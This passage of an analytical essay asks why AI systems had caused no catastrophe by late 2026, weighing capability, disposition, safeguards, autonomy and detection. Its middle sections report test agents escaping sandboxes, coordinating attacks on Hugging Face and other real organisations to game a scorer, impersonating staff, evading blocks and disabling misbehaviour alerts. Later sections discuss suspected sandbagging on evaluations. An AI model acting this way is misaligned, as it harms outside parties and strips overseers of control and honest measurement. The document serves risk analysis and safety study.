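Three years may also overstate the exposure. If only agents from the past six months have been capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the relevant period is half a year. At a rate of one catastrophe a year, the probability of six months without one is 61%, and the odds of 19 to 1 shrink to about 1.6 to 1. The result depends heavily on the date from which exposure is counted, and the capability explanation itself implies a late date.

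Keeping chance as the null hypothesis doesn't mean assuming the risk is zero. The blog post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors found no study showing that the virus could pass between people, because nobody had yet done one, and told the public not to worry. The post criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for similarly concluding that society should press ahead with AI because nobody can predict its effects.

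The record barely changes the odds among the explanations, so any choice among them depends heavily on the prior odds, and historical base rates are an unreliable source for those. The same post notes that one person could count a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed humanity, and put the risk from AI near 0%, while another could count about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor and put it near 100%. Both need an argument for their choice of comparison. Giving each of the five explanations a 20% chance doesn't solve the problem, because splitting the safeguards explanation into filters and human oversight would raise its share without any new evidence.

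### Redundant barriers

In each of the four worlds, one unusually small factor is the main reason catastrophes are rare. Real deployments may have several strong barriers at once. If n stays at 10,000 and d at 0.1, but k and f are each one in a million, the rate is one catastrophe per billion years. Removing the safeguards would raise it to 0.001 a year, and three quiet years would still have a probability of 99.7%. Making every attempt competent while keeping the safeguards would have the same effect. Both changes together would produce 1,000 catastrophes a year.

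Either barrier is enough to prevent a catastrophe without the other. If a company switched off its filters for a year and saw no harm, it would learn only that something else was sufficient that year, not that the filters were useless. A barrier can also weaken unnoticed while another holds, and the record will stay quiet until the second one fails.

Redundancy makes a system safer only if the safety techniques don't all fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare a single technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If any one of the ten is enough and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, so that all fail whenever one does, the chance is still 10%, the same as using just one of the ten.

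Dung and Mai then examine seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of their weaknesses. These conditions include an extreme or sudden jump in capability, since a technique may work up to some level of ability and fail beyond it, and developers' unwillingness to accept drawbacks of safety such as a less useful product. The analysis is theoretical and covers training and design methods, so it does not show that filters and sandboxes fail together. It does show why the number of barriers is a poor measure of how much protection they give. A quiet record can't show whether barriers are independent, because barriers that would all fail under the same condition perform just as well as independent ones until that condition arises.

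### Where the product model is weakest

Correlation can also make the product model's estimate wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year, of which ten are competent, and safeguards miss ten of the 1,000. Multiplying the averages gives 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.1 catastrophes a year. The actual number could be anywhere from zero, if the safeguards miss only clumsy attempts, to ten, if they miss all the competent ones. Skilled attackers may be better at evading filters, which would raise the number.

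The definition of f avoids this mistake by counting only failures against *competent* attempts. The product is correct as long as each factor is conditional on the earlier ones.

Changing one factor may also change the others. Setting k to 1 in the safeguards world raised the rate to 0.1 a year, assuming f stayed at 0.0001. If the extra skill also helped attackers get past safeguards, and f rose to 0.01, the rate would be 10 a year. Operators may also hand more work to a more competent agent, which raises n, while a model that can predict it would be caught may make fewer attempts, which lowers d. The rates in the second table are therefore a guide to what each change does by itself, not forecasts.

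None of this helps us use the record to choose among the explanations. At a constant rate, the probability of a quiet record depends only on the product of the factors, and linked factors can multiply to 0.01 in as many ways as independent ones can.

Assuming a constant rate is also a problem because copies of a model share the same weights and so tend to share the same flaws. Suppose training has a 1% chance of producing a model that attempts harm in every opening, and otherwise produces one that never does. The average value of d is then 0.01, and with 10,000 openings, k at 1 and f at 0.1, the average rate is 10 catastrophes a year. The probability of three quiet years is still 99%, because either every copy is dangerous or none is. If the rate were a constant 10 a year, three quiet years would be almost impossible.

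*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows the same effect with stars. In its toy example, the chance that intelligent life arises at a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Taking the midpoint of 0.1 for each factor gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 with intelligent life, and the probability of an empty galaxy is about 4 in 10^44. But drawing each factor at random from its range leaves the galaxy empty 21% of the time. All the stars share the same nine factors, so if a few of those are very low, life is unlikely everywhere.

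A huge number of conversations with language models may therefore contain very few independent tests of whether training works. In the imaginary example, three quiet years would be overwhelming evidence that this model was one of the harmless ones, but much weaker evidence about the next model, because a new training run brings a new chance of the flaw.

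## Agents that reached real systems in 2026

The absence of a catastrophe reflects only the combined effect of access, intent, skill and failed safeguards, but investigators can examine each factor separately after a precursor incident. Several break-ins by agents came to light in 2026, and no operator in these cases wanted to harm the organisation that the agent attacked.

Most of these incidents began in cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer measures how well a model can attack computers. In a common format, the capture-the-flag exercise, the agent has to break into a fictional target on a closed network and retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag. Testers normally switch off the filters that protect released products, because a filter that blocked the attack would hide the model's skill. In these incidents, agents that were supposed to attack fictional targets attacked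 real organisations.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a software flaw. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and that the agents rarely gave up even when a task looked impossible.

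Agents had begun getting around the isolation two months earlier. In May, during training, some left notes for one another on an internal service that supplied software packages, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed part of this at the time. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call traced a 27 June monitoring alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that nobody needed to stop it.

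The agents' traffic knocked out the package service on 4 July. OpenAI closed the holes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but on 8 July agents were back on the internet with a new message board. They entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, ran code on dozens of servers, and took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's summary of the company's timeline. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it had already gone to the police but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

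The agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI first noticed a problem on 19 July, when a security alert led it to begin stopping the runs. Hugging Face had ended the attack on its own systems six days earlier. OpenAI linked the runs to that attack on 20 July and told the public the next day.

OpenAI let two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises studying the agents' behaviour (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how ExploitGym's scoring program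 worked, so that they could trick it. They had already found a way to produce flags by cheating, but their reasoning included the concern that the program would also check their method. OpenAI says that its version of the program did not do this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Some agents read the board and declined to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Another stopped because the plan would harm real infrastructure without authorisation, then went ahead after a peer posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Training had evidently left these models with some reluctance, but the peer's message overcame it in that agent.

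The sandbox was the main safeguard, and it failed. OpenAI had not applied the filters, standing instructions and automatic review of actions that it uses in its products. It also was not running its chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Tests after the event suggested that the ordinary ChatGPT set-up can make such break-ins more than 100 times rarer, and that the current monitors would have alerted staff over a day before the breach. However, OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring with the incident in mind, so the second result may overstate how well the monitoring works.

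### Four breaches by Claude models

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test logs. It began on 23 July and had found three breaches by the next day. It started notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and disclosed the breaches on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest activity dated from April. In each case, Anthropic had given the agent a capture-the-flag exercise built by the security firm Irregular and told it that it had no internet access. The agent did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The filters and monitoring used for released models were off, although the models kept their safety training. They worked alone, in runs of about 10 to 34 hours.

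Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching a fictional target that happened to have the same name as a real company's website. In four runs it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In each run it eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and the agent used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. PyPI's automatic defences took the package down after about an hour.

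An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped on its own after concluding that the company was real and unconnected to the exercise. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking in most of the new runs, so the original stop is weak evidence of a good disposition.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth breach in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. The breach dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that the agent accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept the session going. The agent tried to give up seven more times, then broke into an outside party's machine, gathered credentials and read one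 person's personal information. The session ended only when the agent used up its allowance of text. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 September. It searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

In July, Anthropic called the first three breaches closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the agents had described the internet as a simulation in their reasoning. In September it withdrew that judgement, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. It now attributes the breaches to reasoning biased towards whatever let the task continue and to recklessness about harm.

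The best evidence for the change comes from an experiment on the Mythos 5 transcript. Researchers edited it to strengthen the signs that the internet was real, then let the model continue. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as often as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, becoming much less likely to proceed when there were hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

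### Incidents at outside testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered similar behaviour while Anthropic was still investigating. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 attempts at two cyber challenges between 25 and 28 July, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Noqta, Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and the actions included an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project using fake identities.

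AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had the developers' filters turned off, so the agents did not have to escape to reach real systems. But CyberScoop reported that AISI said publicly on 4 August that the behaviour went further than it had anticipated. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. It worked with GitHub, the code-hosting site involved, to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users they had contacted.

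On the same day, OpenAI acknowledged that one of its models had attacked a real website during an exercise run by Irregular. According to a summary by Hexnode, a software vendor, a configuration error had given the model internet access, and the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. The model exploited a basic weakness there and used credentials associated with the site. Irregular paused its evaluations and notified those affected. At that point it had found no impact beyond the site's own data. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an evaluation with the same naming error, in which the instructions listed the correct internal addresses and the vast majority of runs stayed inside the simulation.

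The October case is different because some of the ordinary safeguards were on. Trajectory Labs, a safety research company, tested how agents behave when given an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to problems that do not exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and told them never to give up. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that the protections built into the model's commercial interface were active. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has not independently confirmed this.

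On 20 October about 40 of these agents began probing Epoch AI's real website for administrators' passwords and evaluation logs. Epoch AI noticed and set up a hotline through which the agents could write to its staff. Within three hours the agents had sent 487 messages, some in the names of real employees, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy. Nobody had told them to impersonate anyone or break into a site. Trajectory Labs discovered the activity in the transcripts and warned Epoch AI the next morning.

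The two organisations moved the test to a local copy of the website. On 23 October some agents recognised it as a copy and returned to the real one, and they got around further blocks as the testers added them. Epoch AI agreed to more experiments with internet access from 26 October, and the agents again bombarded the site. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says that the agents reached no private data in any of the three episodes. Geekweek Interia's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November, and the case was in the press by 17 November.

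### Incidents that outsiders found

Some agents' activity became known only because outsiders noticed the traces it left. On 4 September a group called the Nightingale Collective published evidence that agents had left about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki to share answers and ways around restrictions during a web research task. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. Transluce, a research organisation, later dated the activity to between 24 May and 22 June.

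Transluce's researchers then examined the public logs of a web security service that agents had been using to get around limits on their internet access. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 23 September 2026) reports agent activity going back to at least 6 March and three attempts to hack providers of public data. The targets were the University of New Mexico and the website Data USA in late May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency, on 20 and 21 June. The researchers link at least some of this activity to agents previously attributed to OpenAI.

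A week later, the same team, Cable and colleagues, reported two more crude, failed attempts against a US Department of Education database and Canada's national archive. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026) reports no instance in these data of agents obtaining non-public information. The agents seem to have been trying to collect data by whatever route worked. The evidence comes from outside logs, so it shows little about the agents' instructions, their safeguards or why they stopped.

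### What each case does to the explanations

The table judges each case as evidence about one pathway, a destructive cyberattack by an agent acting on its own.

A case weakens the capability explanation if the agent got into an outside system without permission, and slightly supports it if the agent tried and failed. It weakens the disposition explanation if the agent continued despite signs that the target was real or off limits. It weakens the safeguards explanation if an active safeguard failed to contain the agent. It supports the autonomy explanation if the break-in followed access that the operator had granted, even by mistake, and weakens it if the agent obtained that access itself. The detection column covers only the weaker version of the detection explanation, in which the unseen events were precursors.

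| Case | Capability | Disposition | Safeguards | Autonomy | Detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Supports |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name | Weakens | Weakens | Open | Supports | Supports |
| Claude Mythos 5 and the malicious package | Weakens | Weakens | Open | Supports | Supports |
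| Anthropic's research model, which stopped | Weakens | Open | Open | Supports | Supports |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Weakens | Open | Open | Supports | Supports |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI, July | Supports | Weakens | Open | Open | Open |
| OpenAI model in Irregular's exercise | Weakens | Open | Open | Supports | Open |
| Agents on public data sites, May and June | Supports | Open | Weakens | Weakens | Supports |
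| Gemini agents and Epoch AI, October | Supports | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |

Some of these marks depend on a choice of category. Anthropic believes its breaches would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. In the table, the open connection counts as extra autonomy because the agents had no barrier to get past. Someone who counts it as missing containment would move that support to the safeguards column.

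The capability column also needs careful reading, because a break-in is only a precursor to a catastrophe, and several of these relied on weak passwords or similarly basic weaknesses. Only the Hugging Face attack combined previously unknown flaws in several systems. That attack is strong evidence that models in 2026 could attack a competent company, and weaker evidence that they could have caused a catastrophe.

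### How far the cases can be trusted

Nearly all of these agents were in training or testing, usually with a product's normal safeguards reduced or missing. In its first search, Anthropic checked 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found breaches in six, about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%, but it had deliberately given its agents internet access and also counted failed attempts. Neither figure is a good estimate of the rate in ordinary use, where hardly anyone asks a model to attack a computer.

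Agents have also caused milder incidents during ordinary work. On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing two internal coding tasks had weakened and turned off alerts in a system meant to flag their misbehaviour. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that the company listed no outside party as affected and said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

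The accounts come largely from the companies whose models misbehaved. They include details that a company protecting its image might have omitted, such as the warnings OpenAI missed before July and the full Mythos 5 transcript, which Anthropic published. But OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood investigation to the agents' behaviour during 7–13 July, so it did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI's claim that ordinary safeguards would have prevented the breach has therefore not been independently checked. Anthropic makes a similar claim for its own filters, but says one of its new reasoning monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's talk of a simulation misled the monitor too.

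Anthropic changed its mind within six weeks, which is another reason to be cautious about any first account. The company has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four breaches.

### Why the harm stayed small

Several layers of defence may have limited the damage, with one holding when another failed. PyPI removed the package within about an hour, Hugging Face shut the agents out two days after they reached its production systems, and Epoch AI's private data stayed private. But most of these barriers belonged to the targets, so they count as ordinary resilience rather than safeguards. The developers' own layers were mostly off, broken or slow. There was little defence in depth where the target was not watching. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed the intrusion, and the January session ended because the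 agent ran out of budget.

The other reading is that the harm stayed small because causing more would not have served any agent's goal. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in its four cases and no attempt to conceal evidence. A Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents at Hugging Face had enough control to do much more damage than they did, which fits this reading better than the first. OpenAI's finding that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group is some evidence against it, but they still seem to have done this to pass the test.

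If the second reading is right, it supports the disposition explanation less than it may seem to. An agent trying to get a test answer has no reason to wreck a company's servers, whether or not training has made it unwilling to do so. Great damage would not have helped the agents in these cases, so the cases don't show what the same agents would do if it did help. According to The Decoder, METR's questions for future investigations include whether the agent would have been willing to go further under different circumstances.

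Both readings can be partly true, and they lead to different expectations about future incidents. If the targets' defences were decisive, similar incidents should stay small as long as defenders keep pace with the agents. But if the agents' narrow aims were decisive, the size of the next incident will depend on what the agent's task happens to reward. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators suggests in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one.

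## Insufficient capability

The capability explanation is the simplest of the five. Written out as an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

- Each pathway to a catastrophe requires certain abilities.
- On every pathway, tests show that models have lacked at least one of them.
- The tests bring out the most that the models can do.
- Therefore no attempt could have succeeded.

Causing a catastrophe takes skill, but the model doesn't have to supply all of it. An agent attacking a network on its own needs every ability the attack requires, so one missing ability is enough to stop it. But a microbiologist using a chatbot can supply the skills it lacks. Insufficient capability therefore explains the absence of catastrophic misuse only if the person and the model would fail together, which can't be established by testing the model alone.

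Developers can make a similar argument about a model they want to release. Buhl and colleagues sketch one in which the developer sets red lines for dangerous capabilities and presents evidence that the model is below them. The developer leaves a buffer for a year of expected improvements in prompting and scaffolding, and has to make a new case once the buffer runs out. An explanation of why past models haven't caused a catastrophe has to make a similar allowance for better prompting and scaffolding.

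### Biological weapons

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial from the summer of 2025 that provides the best evidence of a missing ability. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus of a type used in gene therapy from its genetic sequence, without a protocol or a teacher. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without models.

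Four of the people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those without them (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with models did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), though the difference was not quite statistically significant. A larger share of that group also completed each step for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. An analysis added after the trial estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, but the interval around that estimate included no effect. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

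The developers' safety classifiers were off during the trial, so they can't explain the weak result. The result supports the capability explanation for untrained people using mid-2025 models. It is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills that the novices lacked. Since five novices succeeded without a model, poor teaching by models cannot be the only reason beginners have not made dangerous viruses.

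Later models do very well on written tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's newest flagship model, released on 17 November, scored about 61% on a test of virology problems, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. The model scored only about three points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did worse than earlier models on two other biology tests. But the models of 2025 had also beaten experts on written tests, and they gave the novices no clear advantage in the laboratory.

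The developers now distinguish between known and novel weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, rates a model High in biology if, roughly, it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. The next level, Critical, includes helping an expert create a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra High in its system card, the safety report released with the model. It adds, in passages quoted by thezvi, that it is beginning to prepare for a model that crosses the Critical threshold. Anthropic similarly concluded in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

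These ratings trigger precautions. They mean that OpenAI no longer relies on its models being too unskilled to help with known weapons, but they don't prove that a novice with GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed.

### Cyberattacks

The evidence on cyberattacks changed faster. AISI, the UK government's testing body, uses simulated company networks called cyber ranges to test whether an agent can carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it.

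OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. OpenAI rates a model Critical if, without human help, it can either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the threshold. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in one test, it found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to go from an ordinary account to full control.

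Irregular, an outside security firm, also found a large improvement when it compared the two models on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the success rates.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Agents start without login credentials and have to take control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never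 succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026), so an attacker could afford many failed runs.

AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, as testers normally do. The task was also easier than a real attack because no security team was watching, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, and a configuration error gave the agents more access at the start than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest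 models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

To do a billion dollars of damage after breaking in, an attacker has to reach something valuable enough and wreck it faster than its owners can contain the attack and restore their backups. Zero Energy didn't test these steps, because it ended once the agent had recovered an administrator's password hash.

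### Long autonomous work

An agent trying to evade its developer's control and do serious damage might have to pursue a plan for days or weeks. METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, measures something close to this ability. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected an error that had inflated recent values by up to 20%, which is small compared with the roughly 60-fold increase between these models.

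By May 2026, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes nearly every task in a set, the results can show that its horizon is longer than most of the tasks, but not how much longer. The measure supported the capability explanation best when it set a low upper limit on models' horizons, but it can no longer do this for the best models.

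The earlier figures could understate the danger, because a model with a horizon of one hour can still complete some longer tasks, and an attacker may be content to succeed one time in twenty. They could also overstate it, because METR's tasks have clear goals and no opponent trying to stop the agent.

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra High in AI self-improvement, the first of its released models to reach that level. According to its system card, research agents may have opportunities to obtain credentials or model weights. This describes a threat but is not evidence that the model could keep itself running against its developer's wishes.

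### How far to trust a failed test

The capability explanation relies on failed tests as evidence of an upper limit on what models can do. Tests are much better at setting a lower limit, because passing shows that a model has the ability being measured, while failing may be the tester's fault. AISI describes its Zero Energy results as minimum capabilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and thinks that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them. Testers also can't always identify what a model lacks. The Decoder notes that when an agent fails on a long cyber range, the tests don't show whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of the plan.

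OpenAI has released two versions of one model that show how refusals can hide an ability. GPT-Rosalind-6, which is available only to approved biology organisations, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. In a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and got 63.3% right, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Treating GPT-6 Astra's refusals as ignorance would have underestimated its knowledge by 15 points. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. GPT-Rosalind-6 scores 85% on this measure, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. This score is probably too high, since the model would have got some of the refused questions wrong, but overestimating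 an ability is safer than underestimating it when the aim is to rule it out.

**Deliberate underperformance.** Correcting for refusals won't reveal what a model can do if it answers badly on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested (evaluation awareness) than GPT-6 Astra did. The newer model did slightly worse on the tests for High biological capability, but Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognized some of the tests and deliberately did worse on them.

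Deliberate underperformance is possible, but the evidence for it is thin. The tests measure different skills, and ordinary changes in training can improve one and worsen another. SecureBio also tested a version without biological safeguards, and it scored slightly lower than the equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra at evading the screening of DNA orders (69.8%, against 72.8%). Because the safeguards had been removed, refusals can't explain the lower score, but deliberate underperformance still could. The earlier experiments on sandbagging suggest that scores alone are unlikely to settle the question. A low score from a model that can recognise tests is therefore weaker evidence of insufficient capability than the same score from GPT-4.

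Good test scores can also exaggerate how dangerous a model would be in real operations. The biology trial is the clearest case, and AISI's ranges have no live defenders. The NCSC's account of recent attacks supports this. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* says the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but said that they exploited known weaknesses and differed mainly in speed, persistence and cost.

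Some of the evidence comes from outside simulations. AISI used a range of leading models to search a staging copy of its own research platform for faults, and reports that the search uncovered a previously unknown misconfiguration that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Tests do differ from real operations, but the gap seems much narrower for computer attacks than for biology, where someone still has to do the laboratory work.

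Most capability tests examine one agent at a time. If each of 700 agents has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^700, or about 99.9%. Copies of one model tend to fail for the same reasons, so the true probability could be far lower. But agents that share their discoveries could do better than independent ones, since each can build on what the others have found.

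GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet it was one of the two models in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The attack doesn't show what Sol could have done alone, but it would have been a serious mistake to infer from the failed runs that Sol posed no threat to a well-run company.

### When lack of skill was enough

In the table, lack of skill counts as an adequate explanation for as long as the available evidence gave good reason to expect an attempt to fail. The dates are approximate.

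| Pathway | Adequate until | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A novice makes a known biological weapon with a model's help | Mid-2025, on the evidence of one imprecise trial | Open |
| An expert makes a novel biological weapon with a model's help | Still adequate, on the developers' judgement | Weakened by doubts about low scores |
| An agent breaks into a weakly defended network by itself | About April 2026 | No longer adequate |
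| An agent breaks into a hardened network by itself | About July 2026 | No longer adequate where nobody is watching the network |
| An agent sustains a harmful plan for weeks | About the end of 2025 | Open, because the tests give no upper limit |

Lack of skill is enough to explain why language models did not cause a catastrophe through cyberattacks for more than three of the four years since ChatGPT's launch. It is enough to explain the second half of 2026 only if the models cannot turn a break-in into a catastrophe. That may well be the case, but no published test has established it.

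### Sceptics and pessimists

People with opposite expectations about AI agree that past models were too weak to cause a catastrophe. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, does not think language models can lead to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in September 2026. Someone who shares his view can attribute the lack of a catastrophe to a limit built into the technology, and can expect the same limit to apply to future language models.

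But a catastrophe as defined here doesn't require human-level intelligence. A program that is very bad at planning a holiday could still do a billion dollars of damage to computer networks. So even if LeCun is right about the route to human-level intelligence, insufficient capability might not explain why there has been no catastrophic cyberattack.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect disaster from AI much stronger than today's. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. By superintelligence they mean an AI far better than people at almost every mental task. No such system exists yet, so their view doesn't predict that today's models would have killed anyone, and the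 lack of a catastrophe so far is hardly evidence against it.

The record is also no evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view, because their view and LeCun's both make four years without an AI-caused extinction close to certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1. The threshold of 50 deaths is far below the extinction they fear, so a model could become capable of causing a catastrophe in this sense while remaining much too weak to do that.

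## Benign learned dispositions

A model's disposition is what it would do across many situations, including ones that have not yet come up. In the same way, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Testers and users see only what a model does in the situations they put it in, and they have to infer the rest.

The argument for the disposition explanation runs:

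- Developers train a model on human text, which is full of moral judgements, and then reward conduct they approve of.
- The resulting models behave well in nearly all ordinary use.
- The same training shapes what they would do in rare situations with much more at stake.
- Therefore they would refuse to cause or assist a catastrophe even if they were able to.

The third premise is the hardest to support, because neither training nor ordinary use contains many real chances to kill fifty people.

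### Three dispositions that look alike

A model with a clean record may have stable good conduct, meaning that it would behave well in any situation. It may instead behave well only in situations like those in its training, or only while it expects to be caught or to fail if it tries to do harm. All three kinds of model would behave the same way in everyday use, such as when helping with homework or politely refusing requests.

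| Disposition | Ordinary use | A test the model recognises | An unfamiliar high-stakes job | An unwatched chance to do harm and succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable good conduct | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Good only in situations like training | Good | Good if the test resembles training | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |
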